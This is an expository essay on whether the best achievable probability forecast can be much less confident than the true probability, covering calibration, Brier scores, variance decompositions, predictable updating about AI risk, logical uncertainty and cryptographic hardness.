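# Can the Best Achievable Forecast Be Far Less Confident Than the True Probability?

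## What are a "true probability" and a "best achievable forecast"?

A probability forecast assigns a number from 0 ("certainly false") to 1 ("certainly true") to a claim whose truth the forecaster does not know. People make such forecasts about the weather, elections, medical outcomes, unproved theorems and the long-run effects of artificial intelligence. The number is often middling. A better-placed reasoner might be nearly certain, and the middling number would then reflect only the forecaster's own limits. Whether this can happen, and how far the forecaster's probability can be from the better-placed reasoner's, depends on what we take the forecast to be an estimate of.

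*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) illustrates most of the difficulty with an example from arithmetic. Two friends are out walking when a car passes with the licence plate 7614829. One bets that the number is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) and offers the other odds of 10 to 1. Neither can factor a seven-digit number in their head, but the second friend can tell that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. She also remembers the prime number theorem, which implies that near a large number n, roughly one whole number in every ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near 7.6 million, that is about 6%. Excluding multiples of 2, 3 and 5 multiplies this proportion by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, which gives about 24%, or about 22% if 1/ln n is rounded to 0.06, as Kosoy does. At 10 to 1, the bet is worth taking if the probability that the number is prime is above one in eleven.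 She takes it and loses, because the number is 271 × 28099.

Her reasoning seems sound. But the digits on the plate already determined that the number was not prime, and a reasoner with unlimited time and computing power would have given "prime" a probability of 0 after the same glimpse of the car.

### Measuring a forecast

Her 24% is a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The 6% she started from is a *base rate*, which is how often things of the same kind (here, whole numbers of about this size) turn out to be prime. *Confidence* is how close a probability is to 0% or 100%, so 95% and 5% are equally confident and 50% is not confident at all. When the base rate is known, a forecast's distance from it can be a more useful measure. The two measures can rank forecasts differently. Moving from 6% to 24% made her less confident, since 24% is closer to 50%, but the work she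 did took her forecast 18 percentage points away from the base rate.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If it rains on 80 of the 100 days for which a forecaster announced 0.8, she is calibrated at 0.8. She is perfectly calibrated if the same holds for every probability she uses. Tang (2025), in *Ramsey’s Reliabilism*, takes this definition from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen and then shows that calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Suppose it rains in Bali on 70% of days, and a forecaster says 0.7 every morning, regardless of the season or the clouds. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are almost no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a given day.

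So we also want a score that rewards telling wet days from dry ones. According to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, meteorologists had disagreed for more than half a century about how to score forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale. The *Brier score*, named after him, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the score for a set of forecasts is the mean of the individual scores. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives an example with forecasts of 0.92 and 0.34 for two events. If the first event happens and the second does not, the scores are 0.0064 and 0.1156, and their mean is 0.061.

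The squaring matters. Suppose a forecaster's honest credence is q and she reports r. By her own lights the expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

She has no control over the second term, and the first is smallest when r = q. With a credence of 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.5, and 0.30 if she reports 1. Statisticians call a rule *proper* if a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her actual credence. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by reporting 1, so the rule would reward her for exaggerating. Any argument about whether forecasts are too timid or too bold needs a score that doesn't encourage either.

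### Three things people call the "true probability"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts of probability: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is, and a physical feature of systems such as a radium atom that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. A forecast is a person's confidence, and its target can be either of the other two. People who look back on a forecast often use a third target, what actually happened.

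*Chance* is the physical probability fixed by the process that produces the outcome. *Ideal credence* is the credence that a reasoner with unlimited time and reasoning power would have given only the forecaster's evidence. It is close to what philosophers call evidential probability, though they dispute whether the two are the same. The *outcome*, observed afterwards, is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

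For a fair coin shortly before the toss, chance and ideal credence are both 0.5. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis connects them with the Principal Principle, the rule that someone who is sure of the chance and has no inside information about the result should have a credence equal to it. Once the coin has landed and a hand covers it, no randomness remains, so the chance of heads is 0 or 1, but the ideal credence of someone who cannot see the coin is still 0.5. The statistician David Spiegelhalter puts audiences in this position and reports, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, that most people hesitate and then grudgingly repeat "50–50".

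The chance of an event, the ideal credence in it and its outcome can all have different values. Suppose a sealed envelope holds a slip stating the bias of a coin that nobody has yet tossed. In figures taken from one of Lewis's examples, the forecaster has credence 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. The forecaster's credence in heads should then be the weighted average, 62%. If the chance written on the slip is 80%, the ideal credence is still 62%, and the outcome will be 0 or 1. A forecaster who reasons perfectly will therefore give a probability less confident than the chance unless they open the envelope.

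The pattern is different for a sum. Someone who gets a two-second look at a bill with forty prices can say little better than 0.5 when asked whether the total is an odd number of pence. The ideal credence is 0 or 1, matching the outcome, because the bill contains all the evidence needed. The chance also matches the outcome, if sums have chances at all (Lewis left open whether every proposition has one). The licence plate example follows the same pattern.

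How interesting the gap is depends on what "true probability" means. If it means the outcome itself, every forecast other than 0 or 1 is less confident than the truth, and the question becomes trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a function assigning 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood satisfies the axioms of probability, but rejects it as an interpretation because probabilities must at least be able to take values in between. That function is still hard to beat as a standard for judging forecasts, and the same entry calls it "the ultimate expert".

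The chance of an event can change over time. In another of Lewis's examples, a walker enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork, with a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 bad luck has cut the chance to 26%. By 11:45 it is 78%, and at 11:49 the walker arrives and it becomes 100%. The later rise to 78% does not make a 42% forecast at 11:00 wrong. A deeper problem is that it may be impossible to find out what the chance is. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, assume that each individual has a probability p\* of, say, surviving five years after a cancer diagnosis, and they allow every p\* to be exactly 0 or 1. They point out that records of who lived and who died cannot show whether the process was deterministic. If it was, every forecast between 0 and 1 differs from the chance, however good the forecaster.

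### The reply that no true probability exists

Subjectivists think it is a mistake to look for a true probability. The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti wrote in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* that probability does not exist. Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist Part III* reprints the passage, in which he classes objective probability with phlogiston, the cosmic ether, and fairies and witches. Spiegelhalter argues more gently that we can check a temperature forecast against a thermometer, but no instrument can check a 70% forecast of rain, because it either rains or it doesn't. He says even 50–50 for a coin rests on judgment, and he sometimes demonstrates this to an audience by tossing a two-headed coin.

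He allows some exceptions. He sets the quantum world aside, and he accepts that it may be reasonable to speak of "the" probability for roulette wheels, shuffled cards, large collections of gas molecules and the mixing of chromosomes, because they behave so regularly. He also uses a theorem of de Finetti's, which applies when someone's probability for any sequence of results does not depend on the order of the results. De Finetti proved that this person must act as if each result had some fixed, unknown chance, with their belief spread over the possible values of that chance. Chance in this sense is a way of organising one's own beliefs, which is less than most people mean by a true probability.

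*What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”* (Costa, 2026) objects to the "as if". Costa argues that probability, for de Finetti, was the logic of coherent belief, not a useful fiction. Costa compares him with the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that probability describes a state of knowledge, so two rational people with the same information should, at least ideally, give the same number.

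This dispute doesn't affect the outcome reading, since nobody in it doubts that it rained. On Spiegelhalter's terms, the chance reading applies to the casino and the gas cylinder but to hardly anything else. Jaynes's view leaves ideal credence as defined. On de Finetti's view, perfect reasoners can start from different opinions and still have different credences about rain after seeing the same evidence, so an empirical question may have a range of ideal credences. But they can't differ about the licence plate if finite arithmetic counts as logic. The standard axioms give every logical truth probability 1, so every coherent reasoner must then give "7614829 is prime" a probability of 0. Even a strict subjectivist would have to accept that target and admit that 24% missed it.

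### What holds a forecaster back

A forecaster may lack evidence, time or reasoning capacity, and each calls for a different remedy. In the envelope case the forecaster lacks evidence, and more thinking would not help. In the plate case, Kosoy stresses, the information is complete. Classical Bayesian theory treats lack of information as the only source of uncertainty, so it cannot account for the friend's 24%. The friend mainly lacked time. With a pencil and perhaps half an hour, she could have gone on dividing by 7, 11, 13 and so on until she reached 271, the fifty-eighth prime. A six-year-old who has not learned to divide lacks the capacity, and would not find the factor even in a month. Time and capacity overlap, since a quicker reasoner can do more in the same hour, but the distinction is useful because some problems need an idea that extra hours alone may never supply.

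The ideal reasoner has only the forecaster's evidence, so missing evidence can make a forecast differ from the chance, as in the envelope example, but not from the ideal credence. Only limits on time and reasoning can make a forecast differ from the ideal credence. Whether they can do so systematically is a question for the formal theory of bounded estimators.

More work can also move a forecast away from the truth for a while. Each prime that fails to divide 7614829 makes it a little more likely that the number is prime. Had the friend continued with her method, her credence would have passed 30% after the division by 11 and kept rising for nearly the whole half hour, to a little over 60%. It would then have dropped to 0 when she found that 271 divides the number.

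### Why only a method can be "best"

More careful work gave worse numbers for most of the way, and judged on this question alone, the best forecast requires no arithmetic. The rule "always say composite, with certainty" gets a perfect Brier score on this plate, while the friend's 24% gets a penalty of 0.056. The rule scores better only because the answer happens to suit it. For any yes-or-no question, either "always 0" or "always 1" gets a perfect score.

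The lazy rule's flaw shows up only over many plates. The table gives mean Brier scores for three rules that differ only in the probability they assign to "prime". It uses the prime number theorem for the frequencies.

| Rule | This plate | All numbers of about this size | Those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.237 |
| Always the base rate, 6.3% | 0.004 | 0.059 | 0.211 |
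| Try 2, 3 and 5; say 0 if one divides, otherwise 24% | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.181 |

The order on the single plate is the reverse of the order on either class. Someone might cheat by writing the right answer for 7614829 into the third rule, but the gain over millions of numbers would be too small to notice.

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey made the general point in 1926. As Tang reconstructs his view, we can praise or blame a single opinion only for being true or false, and when we call it reasonable we are praising it indirectly, through the mental habit that produced it. Ramsey's example is the habit of concluding that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow. The best degree of belief for someone with that habit is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. He granted that being always right and always certain would be a higher ideal, but thought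 it "more suited to God than to man". Kosoy likewise defines optimality over many cases, using a probability distribution over questions. An estimator is optimal if no other estimator that runs in a comparable time has an appreciably lower expected squared error across that distribution.

A forecaster's *achievable forecast* comes from the method that scores best over a class of questions, among the methods she has the evidence, time and capacity to carry out. The *gap* is the difference between that forecast and the true probability, in whichever sense is specified. If she can test divisibility only by 2, 3 and 5 in her head, her achievable forecast for the plate is about 24%, the ideal credence is 0, and the gap is about 24 points.

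The definition leaves the choice of class open to dispute. The friend treated 7614829 as an ordinary number of its size, but it was also a number that somebody had just offered to bet was composite. If that person had been good at factoring, the share of primes among such numbers would have been far below 24%. Kosoy's story rules this out by making the other friend a guesser, but real forecasters seldom get such an assurance. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates it with its author's own probability of living to 80, for which there is one frequency among males, another among non-smokers, and presumably another among philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. Narrowing the class until it fits perfectly doesn't solve the problem. Dwork and colleagues observe that every patient is unique once the data on each are rich enough,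 and a class with one member brings back the rule that always gives 0.

Elections and wars are harder still, since nothing quite like them happens twice. One option is to group the judgments instead of the events. A 70% forecast of rain then belongs with all the other occasions on which the forecaster said 70%, and about 70% of those forecasts should come true. Spiegelhalter develops this approach from a definition of Alan Turing's and says it is probably his favourite. It gives a one-off question a class to belong to, but people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about whether we can learn much about a forecaster's forecast for the next fifty years from her record on next week's weather.

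## Can a calibrated forecast be far less confident than the true probability?

Missing information is enough to make a calibrated forecast far less confident than the true probability. Suppose 30% of the pumps in a mechanic's stock have a bad seal. Each of those has a 95% chance of failing within a year, and each of the others has a 5% chance. The mechanic knows these figures but can't tell which pumps have bad seals, and a customer asks how likely the one on the bench is to fail within a year.

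Her best forecast is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. If she says 32% for every pump she sells, about 32% of them will fail, so she is calibrated. But no pump has a 32% chance of failing. A pump with a bad seal has a 95% chance, which is 63 percentage points above her forecast, and a sound one has a 5% chance, which is 27 points below it.

The true probability here is the chance. As in the sealed envelope example, her forecast already matches the ideal credence, and only new evidence about the seal could improve it.

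### Why the middling number is the best one

Write p for the chance, which varies from case to case, and G for everything the forecaster knows. Her best forecast is

q = E[p | G],

the average of p over all the cases that look the same to her. The event happens in a fraction q of those cases, so her mean Brier score is lowest, at q(1 − q), when she reports q. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves the general version for any proper score with only one best report. Every forecast of this form is calibrated, and every other forecast based on the same information has a worse average score.

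Suppose the mechanic can now shake the pump, and that 70% of pumps with a bad seal rattle, as do 30% of pumps with a good seal. Then 42% of the stock rattles, and exactly half of the rattling pumps have bad seals. Her best forecast is now 50% for a rattling pump and about 19% for a silent one. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) shows that extra information always improves the expected score of the best forecast unless it leaves the forecast unchanged. Here it improves her expected score from 0.2176 to 0.1941. But her forecast for a rattling pump has moved from 32% to 50%, the least confident forecast possible, and the true probability for each of these pumps is 45 points away from it.

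### How much the missing information costs

Let b be the base rate, here 0.32. Both p and q average to b over the whole stock. Split the distance of a chance from the base rate into two parts,

p − b = (p − q) + (q − b),

then square both sides and average. The cross term vanishes, because among cases that look alike to the forecaster q − b is a fixed number while p − q averages to zero. That leaves

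Var(p) = Var(q) + E[Var(p | G)].

The final term is the average squared gap between chance and forecast. It can't be negative, so the best forecasts are never more spread out around the base rate than the chances are. In the pump example, Var(p) = 0.3 × 0.63² + 0.7 × 0.27² = 0.1701. Before the mechanic shakes anything, her forecast never varies, so Var(q) is 0 and the average squared gap is 0.1701. Shaking raises Var(q) to 0.0235 and reduces the average squared gap to 0.1466.

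Her loss in Brier score is the same quantity. She says 32% every time, so her expected score is 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.2176. A colleague who has found the labels says 95% or 5%, and has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 with either kind of pump. The difference is 0.1701, which is exactly Var(p). Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive the corresponding difference for any proper score and any chain of forecasters in which each knows everything the previous one knows. In their example, the chance is 0.9 or 0.1, equally often. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but has an expected Brier score 0.16 worse than that of a forecaster who knows the chance each time.

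The size of the loss depends on the score, but its existence doesn't. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The mechanic expects a penalty of 0.627 and her colleague 0.199, a difference of about 0.43 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). This difference is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. For a single pump the divergence is

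p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

the extra penalty to expect from announcing q when the chance is p. It comes to 0.90 for a pump with a bad seal and 0.22 for a sound one, and weighting these by 30% and 70% gives 0.43. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that the average is also the mutual information, which in this case is how much the missing label would tell the mechanic about whether the pump will fail.

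### Other measures of confidence

Variance measures confidence as distance from the base rate, but the result covers far more than that. Take any measure φ that is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. Distance from 50% is convex, and so is squared distance from any fixed number. Jensen's inequality then gives φ(E[p | G]) ≤ E[φ(p) | G], and averaging over everything the forecaster might know gives

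E[φ(q)] ≤ E[φ(p)].

So by any convex measure, the best forecasts are on average no more confident than the chances.

Economists use the same fact to compare sources of information. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a less informative signal as a noisier version of a more informative one, and gives the example of someone who takes two readings and forgets the second. As a result, beliefs formed from the noisier signal are less spread out, which Kirk (2026) relies on in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*.

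"No more confident" includes equally confident, as the rattle example shows. The true chance is always 45 points from 50%, and the mechanic's original forecast is 18 points from 50%. After she shakes the pump, her forecast is exactly 50% for 42% of pumps and 31 points from 50% for the others, so the average distance is still 18 points. She has learned something and scores better, but by this measure she is no more confident on average, because neither of her new forecasts crosses to the other side of 50%. The average squared distance from 50% does rise, from 0.032 to 0.056.

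### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster in the mechanic's position might be tempted to speak more boldly. She knows that every chance is either 95% or 5%, so why say 50%? Meteorologists have a standard way of working out what boldness costs. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three terms. Group the occasions by the forecast f, and let c be the frequency of the event in each group. Then

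Brier score = E[(f − c)²] − E[(c − b)²] + b(1 − b).

The term (f − c)² measures calibration error. The middle term is *resolution*, or how far the groups differ from the base rate, and it lowers the score. The last term is the uncertainty that comes with the base rate, which no forecaster can change. Murphy's derivation was long, but Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gets the same result by scoring three sets of forecasts: the original forecasts, the same forecasts with each f replaced by its c, and the base rate repeated every time. Calibration error is how much the forecaster would gain by replacing f with c, and resolution is how far the corrected forecasts beat the base rate.

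| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 32% for every pump | 0 | 0 | 0.2176 | 0.2176 |
| Shakes it; says 50% or 19% | 0 | 0.0235 | 0.2176 | 0.1941 |
| Shakes it; says 95% or 5% | 0.0964 | 0.0235 | 0.2176 | 0.2905 |
| Reads the label; says 95% or 5% | 0 | 0.1701 | 0.2176 | 0.0475 |
| Reads the label; says 100% or 0% | 0.0025 | 0.1701 | 0.2176 | 0.0500 |

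The bold mechanic in the third row picks her forecasts from the same numbers as the true chances, but she does worse than if she had never touched the pump. She can't tell which number belongs to which pump, so half of her 95% forecasts are for pumps with a 5% chance of failing. Bröcker notes that when forecasts aren't calibrated, a better-informed forecaster may score above or below a worse-informed one.

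Recalibration won't rescue the mechanic who always says 32% either. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that adjusting a forecaster's numbers after the fact can remove only calibration error, and she has none. Any rule that turns 32% into something else turns every 32% into the same thing. (Making an average of several people's forecasts more extreme can help, because they may hold different pieces of information.)

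She can't detect the gap from her track record. The uncertainty term of 0.2176 is the sum of 0.1701, which she could recover by reading labels, and 0.0475, which no one could recover from the chances alone. Her list of failures, like the cancer survival records, fits many different sets of chances, including one in which every pump has a 32% chance of failing and there is no gap. According to *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021), Murphy and Winkler had already observed in 1977 that a forecast with zero calibration error can still have this kind of hidden loss.

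Extra data can establish a minimum for the loss. If someone sorts the pumps by whether they rattle and finds failure rates of 50% and 19%, then at least 0.0235 of the mechanic's score was avoidable. *Beyond calibration* (2022) estimates this loss in neural networks as the variation in true probabilities among cases that received the same confidence score. Finding no such differences is weaker evidence that there is no loss, since the investigator may have sorted by the wrong thing.

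Resolution also depends on what counts as the base rate. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a relative of the Brier score designed for quantities. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 °C compared with the average over all those years, but 0.043 °C compared with a simple forecast based on the previous summer, which picks up some of the warming trend. The simple forecast therefore accounted for nearly half of the apparent skill.

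### The result holds on average, not case by case

The best forecast can also be more confident than the true chance. If 10% of the pumps instead have a 50% chance of failing and the rest have a 2% chance, the best forecast is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.068. This 6.8% forecast is slightly less confident than the true chance for the sound pumps, but far more confident for the faulty ones, because a 50% chance is as uncertain as a chance can be.

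If confidence is measured by distance from 50%, the two effects cancel exactly. The forecast is always 43.2 points away, and the true chance is 48 points away for nine pumps in ten and 0 points away for the rest, which also averages to 43.2. If confidence is measured by distance from the base rate, the true chance is more extreme for every pump, because the 6.8% forecast is the base rate. Saying that the truth is "more confident" than a forecast could mean either, and the difference matters for rare events. A mechanic who hears that her 6.8% forecast is probably too cautious and cuts it to 2% will be exactly right for nine pumps in ten and 48 points too low for the tenth.

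### How large a gap can a forecaster expect?

The requirement that q be an average limits how often the chance can be far above it. Among the cases that look alike to the forecaster, those with p of at least r contribute at least r each to the average, and the rest contribute at least zero. So q is at least r times the proportion of such cases, and

P(p ≥ r | G) ≤ q/r.

This is Markov's inequality. If a mechanic says 32%, at most 0.32/0.95, or about 34%, of her pumps can have a 95% or higher chance of failing. The actual share is 30%, which is below the limit because her sound pumps still have a 5% chance of failing. The share can reach the limit only if the other pumps have no chance of failing.

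The same reasoning applies to ideal credence when the forecaster is unsure what perfect reasoning on her evidence would conclude, provided that her forecast equals the average of the ideal credences she thinks possible. Whether someone with limited reasoning can meet that condition is a separate problem. If the forecaster meets it, a forecast of 5% allows at most a 0.05/0.95 ≈ 5.3% probability that the ideal credence is 95% or higher. She therefore can't forecast 5% and also think a perfect reasoner has a substantial chance of being nearly certain the event will happen, though she can think a perfect reasoner would probably be nearly certain it won't.

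Someone who says 50% has much more freedom. She can give at most about a 53% probability that the ideal credence is 95% or more, and by symmetry the same for 5% or less. She can even be sure that it lies at one end or the other, as the mechanic is sure about the chance for a rattling pump. This is possible because any spread of better-informed credences that averages to q can arise from some possible evidence, a result that *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) credits to the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow. But she should also say 50% if every chance is exactly 50%, so the forecast alone is no evidence that a more confident answer exists.

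*Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) gives limits on gaps in either direction. If one person knows everything the other knows and more, their probabilities can differ by 90 points or more at most 10% of the time. For gaps of 51 points or more, the limit is 49%. For 50 points or more, it is 100%, because a forecaster can say 50% every time while the better-informed person always says 0 or 1. The average gap can't exceed 2b(1 − b), which is never more than 50 points. For the original pumps that limit is 43.5 points, and the mechanic's average gap before she shakes anything is 37.8.

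### Predictable updating

A person's own later opinion can take the place of p. If she expects to learn more and to reason coherently about it, her forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts she might hold later. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this to "doom", his shorthand for an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. His rule is that people should never give more than a 1/x chance that their credence will rise x-fold. This follows from the limit above with r = xq, since q/(xq) = 1/x. For example, they should never think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

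Carlsmith applies the rule to credences that *ever* double, which needs slightly more than Markov's inequality. If the forecaster stops updating the moment her credence reaches 2q, her final credence still averages q, so the chance that it ever reaches 2q is at most a half. The general result is Ville's inequality, which *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) traces to Jean Ville's 1939 doctoral thesis. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains it in gambling terms, saying that in a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most 50%.

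The constraint is severe for very small probabilities. Carlsmith takes a figure of one in five million for doom from the philosopher David Thorstad, who now considers it too generous and doubts that estimating the risk is methodologically sound. Someone who holds that figure can give at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that raises their estimate above 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom can give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

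Carlsmith shows that you can predict the direction of some updates, though people sometimes take the rule to forbid this. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to read the result in a newspaper, you should expect to become more confident, with a 1% chance of a very large move the other way. You can even expect to move towards something you think unlikely. In an example he credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat, 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead and 10% sure that it would kill you if there is, so your credence in dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign a mile before the point where it would be. You should therefore be 80% confident that you will see no sign and that your credence in dying will rise to 10%. The rule permits that, but it doesn't permit you to be 80% confident that your credence will rise to 50%.

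Carlsmith thinks he broke the rule himself. In 2021 he put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5% and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI systems would arrive by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if they arrived. On reflection, he expected that meeting such a system would frighten him much more than that. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards. A coherent forecaster could have assigned at most a 50% chance to this increase in advance, so it is only weak evidence that he broke the rule, and Carlsmith allows that he may have received new evidence. He also warns against keeping an old number just to be consistent, and says that if the 5% was a mistake, the best response is to say "oops" and correct it.

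Mistakes of this kind become measurable over many forecasts. The variance identity implies that a coherent forecaster's average squared movement equals the average fall in q(1 − q). When the mechanic shakes a pump, both are 0.0235. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses this equality to test whether people's beliefs move too much for what they have learned. In a related test on language models, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, examined whether a model's opinion before it reasoned about a question predicted how that opinion would change. It did in forecasting questions, value-laden debates and reviews of academic papers, and the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Where the researchers could check answers, stronger drift went with worse Brier scores.

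## Can limited reasoning alone create the gap?

The mechanic could have closed her gap by reading a label, and the friend who saw the licence plate could have closed hers with half an hour's arithmetic. It would be more troubling if a forecaster had all the evidence, reasoned as well as anyone feasibly could, and could still do no better than a forecast of 50% on questions that a perfect reasoner would answer with certainty. Computer scientists know how to construct such questions, but it is much less clear how many questions about the world are like them.

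### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory can't describe the friend's situation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates this with a digit of π. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The axioms of probability require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. So if φ is true, anyone who obeys the axioms must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, and if φ is false, they must be equally sure of its negation. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*. It rules out what they call *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has.

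The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of coherence for reasoners with limited reasoning power. He later introduced the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone. In chess, for example, the board shows everything relevant, but a program's estimate of its winning chances changes as it searches further ahead.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that a person's probabilities need only respect the logical facts that the person knows. On this view the friend may give "7614829 is prime" a probability of 24% until she finds a factor, when she must lower it to 0. In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed requiring coherence only among the limited set of sentences a reasoner is considering. A person can then be coherent about those sentences without having worked out every consequence of arithmetic.

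These proposals allow intermediate credences but don't determine which one to hold. Hacking's rule allows the friend's 24%, but it would equally allow 3% or 90%. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about relaxations of the axioms in general, because we still need to know what probability to assign before anyone has found the proof. To call 24% the best achievable forecast, we need a standard that a limited reasoner can meet and that rules out 3% and 90%.

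### Forecasts that no feasible test can refute

One such standard is whether anyone could catch the forecaster out. Dwork and colleagues imagine that Nature gives each case i a probability p\*ᵢ and draws the outcome, 1 or 0, accordingly. A predictor gives the same case its own number, p̃ᵢ. Now imagine a second world with the same cases, in which the outcomes come from p̃ᵢ instead. A *distinguisher* is a program that receives a case together with its outcome, outputs 1 or 0, and so tries to tell the two worlds apart. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of distinguishers, with tolerance ε, if every distinguisher A in the class satisfies

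|Pr(A outputs 1 in Nature's world) − Pr(A outputs 1 in the predictor's world)| ≤ ε.

Suppose the mechanic forecasts a 32% chance of failure for every pump, and a distinguisher outputs 1 when a pump both rattles and fails. In reality, 42% of pumps rattle and half of those fail, so the distinguisher outputs 1 for 21% of pumps. In the world that matches her forecasts, only 32% of rattling pumps fail, so it outputs 1 for 13.4% of pumps. The gap is about 0.076, so her forecasts fail the test for any ε below that. If she instead shakes each pump and forecasts 50% when it rattles and 19% when it doesn't, this distinguisher can no longer tell the two worlds apart, though one that could read the labels still would.

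Dwork and colleagues then consider an example in which the cases carry no label to read. Suppose p\* is 1 for half the cases and 0 for the rest, and no efficient program, given a case, can guess which half it belongs to noticeably more than 50% of the time. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to every case now passes. Suppose a distinguisher uses such a program to guess each outcome and outputs 1 if the guess is right. In the predictor's world the outcomes are coin tosses, so the guess is right exactly half the time. In Nature's world it is right as often as the program can identify p\*. The two rates differ only by the program's advantage over a coin toss, which is tiny by assumption. Every forecast is therefore 50 percentage points from the true probability, and no efficient examination of past cases will reveal the error.

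A good predictor in this sense doesn't have to be as complicated as the world. Suppose the distinguishers are circuits of size s, measured in elementary operations, that also receive the prediction for each sampled case. Dwork and colleagues prove that some predictor of size O(s/ε²) passes all their tests, whatever Nature's probabilities are. With ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 times the size of the distinguishers, up to a constant factor. When distinguishers have this access, the standard is essentially calibration overall and within every subgroup that a small circuit could pick out.

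Stronger distinguishers require larger predictors. If distinguishers can also query the predictor on cases they choose, Dwork and colleagues' upper bound on the predictor size needed grows exponentially in 1/ε². They also show that, under plausible assumptions, growth faster than any polynomial is unavoidable when distinguishers have this access.

Like the mechanic's track record, passing the test is no evidence that a gap exists. If every case is a fair coin flip, a forecaster who always says 1/2 passes, and her forecasts equal the true probabilities. A forecaster who passes learns only that critics of a certain power can't improve on her numbers.

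### Questions on which 50% is the best feasible answer

Dwork and colleagues assume a split that nobody can detect, whereas Kosoy constructs one. The construction uses the definition of optimality from the licence plate discussion, under which an estimator is optimal if no other estimator that runs in comparable time has an appreciably lower mean squared error. In the precise version, each question has a size k. An estimator is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of k ("polynomial time"), and a difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every higher power of 1/k.

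The example uses a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Let f be a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. Someone picks two random strings of k bits, x and y, and shows the forecaster f(x) and y. The question is whether x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where y has a 1. If x is 1011 and y is 0110, both have a 1 only in the third position, so the answer is yes.

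Since only one x could have produced f(x), the forecaster has all the information needed, and the ideal credence is 0 or 1. But Kosoy proves that always saying 1/2 is optimal. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.25. Suppose an efficient rival scored 0.25 − δ, and let it answer "yes" with a probability equal to its forecast. Its error rate would be its average distance from the truth, which can't exceed the square root of its average squared distance:

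error rate ≤ √(0.25 − δ) < 0.5 − δ.

So the rival would guess right more than 50% + δ of the time. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that an efficient program with a non-negligible advantage on this question could be used to reverse f, which contradicts the assumption that f is one-way. Cryptographers call such a bit a *hard-core predicate*.

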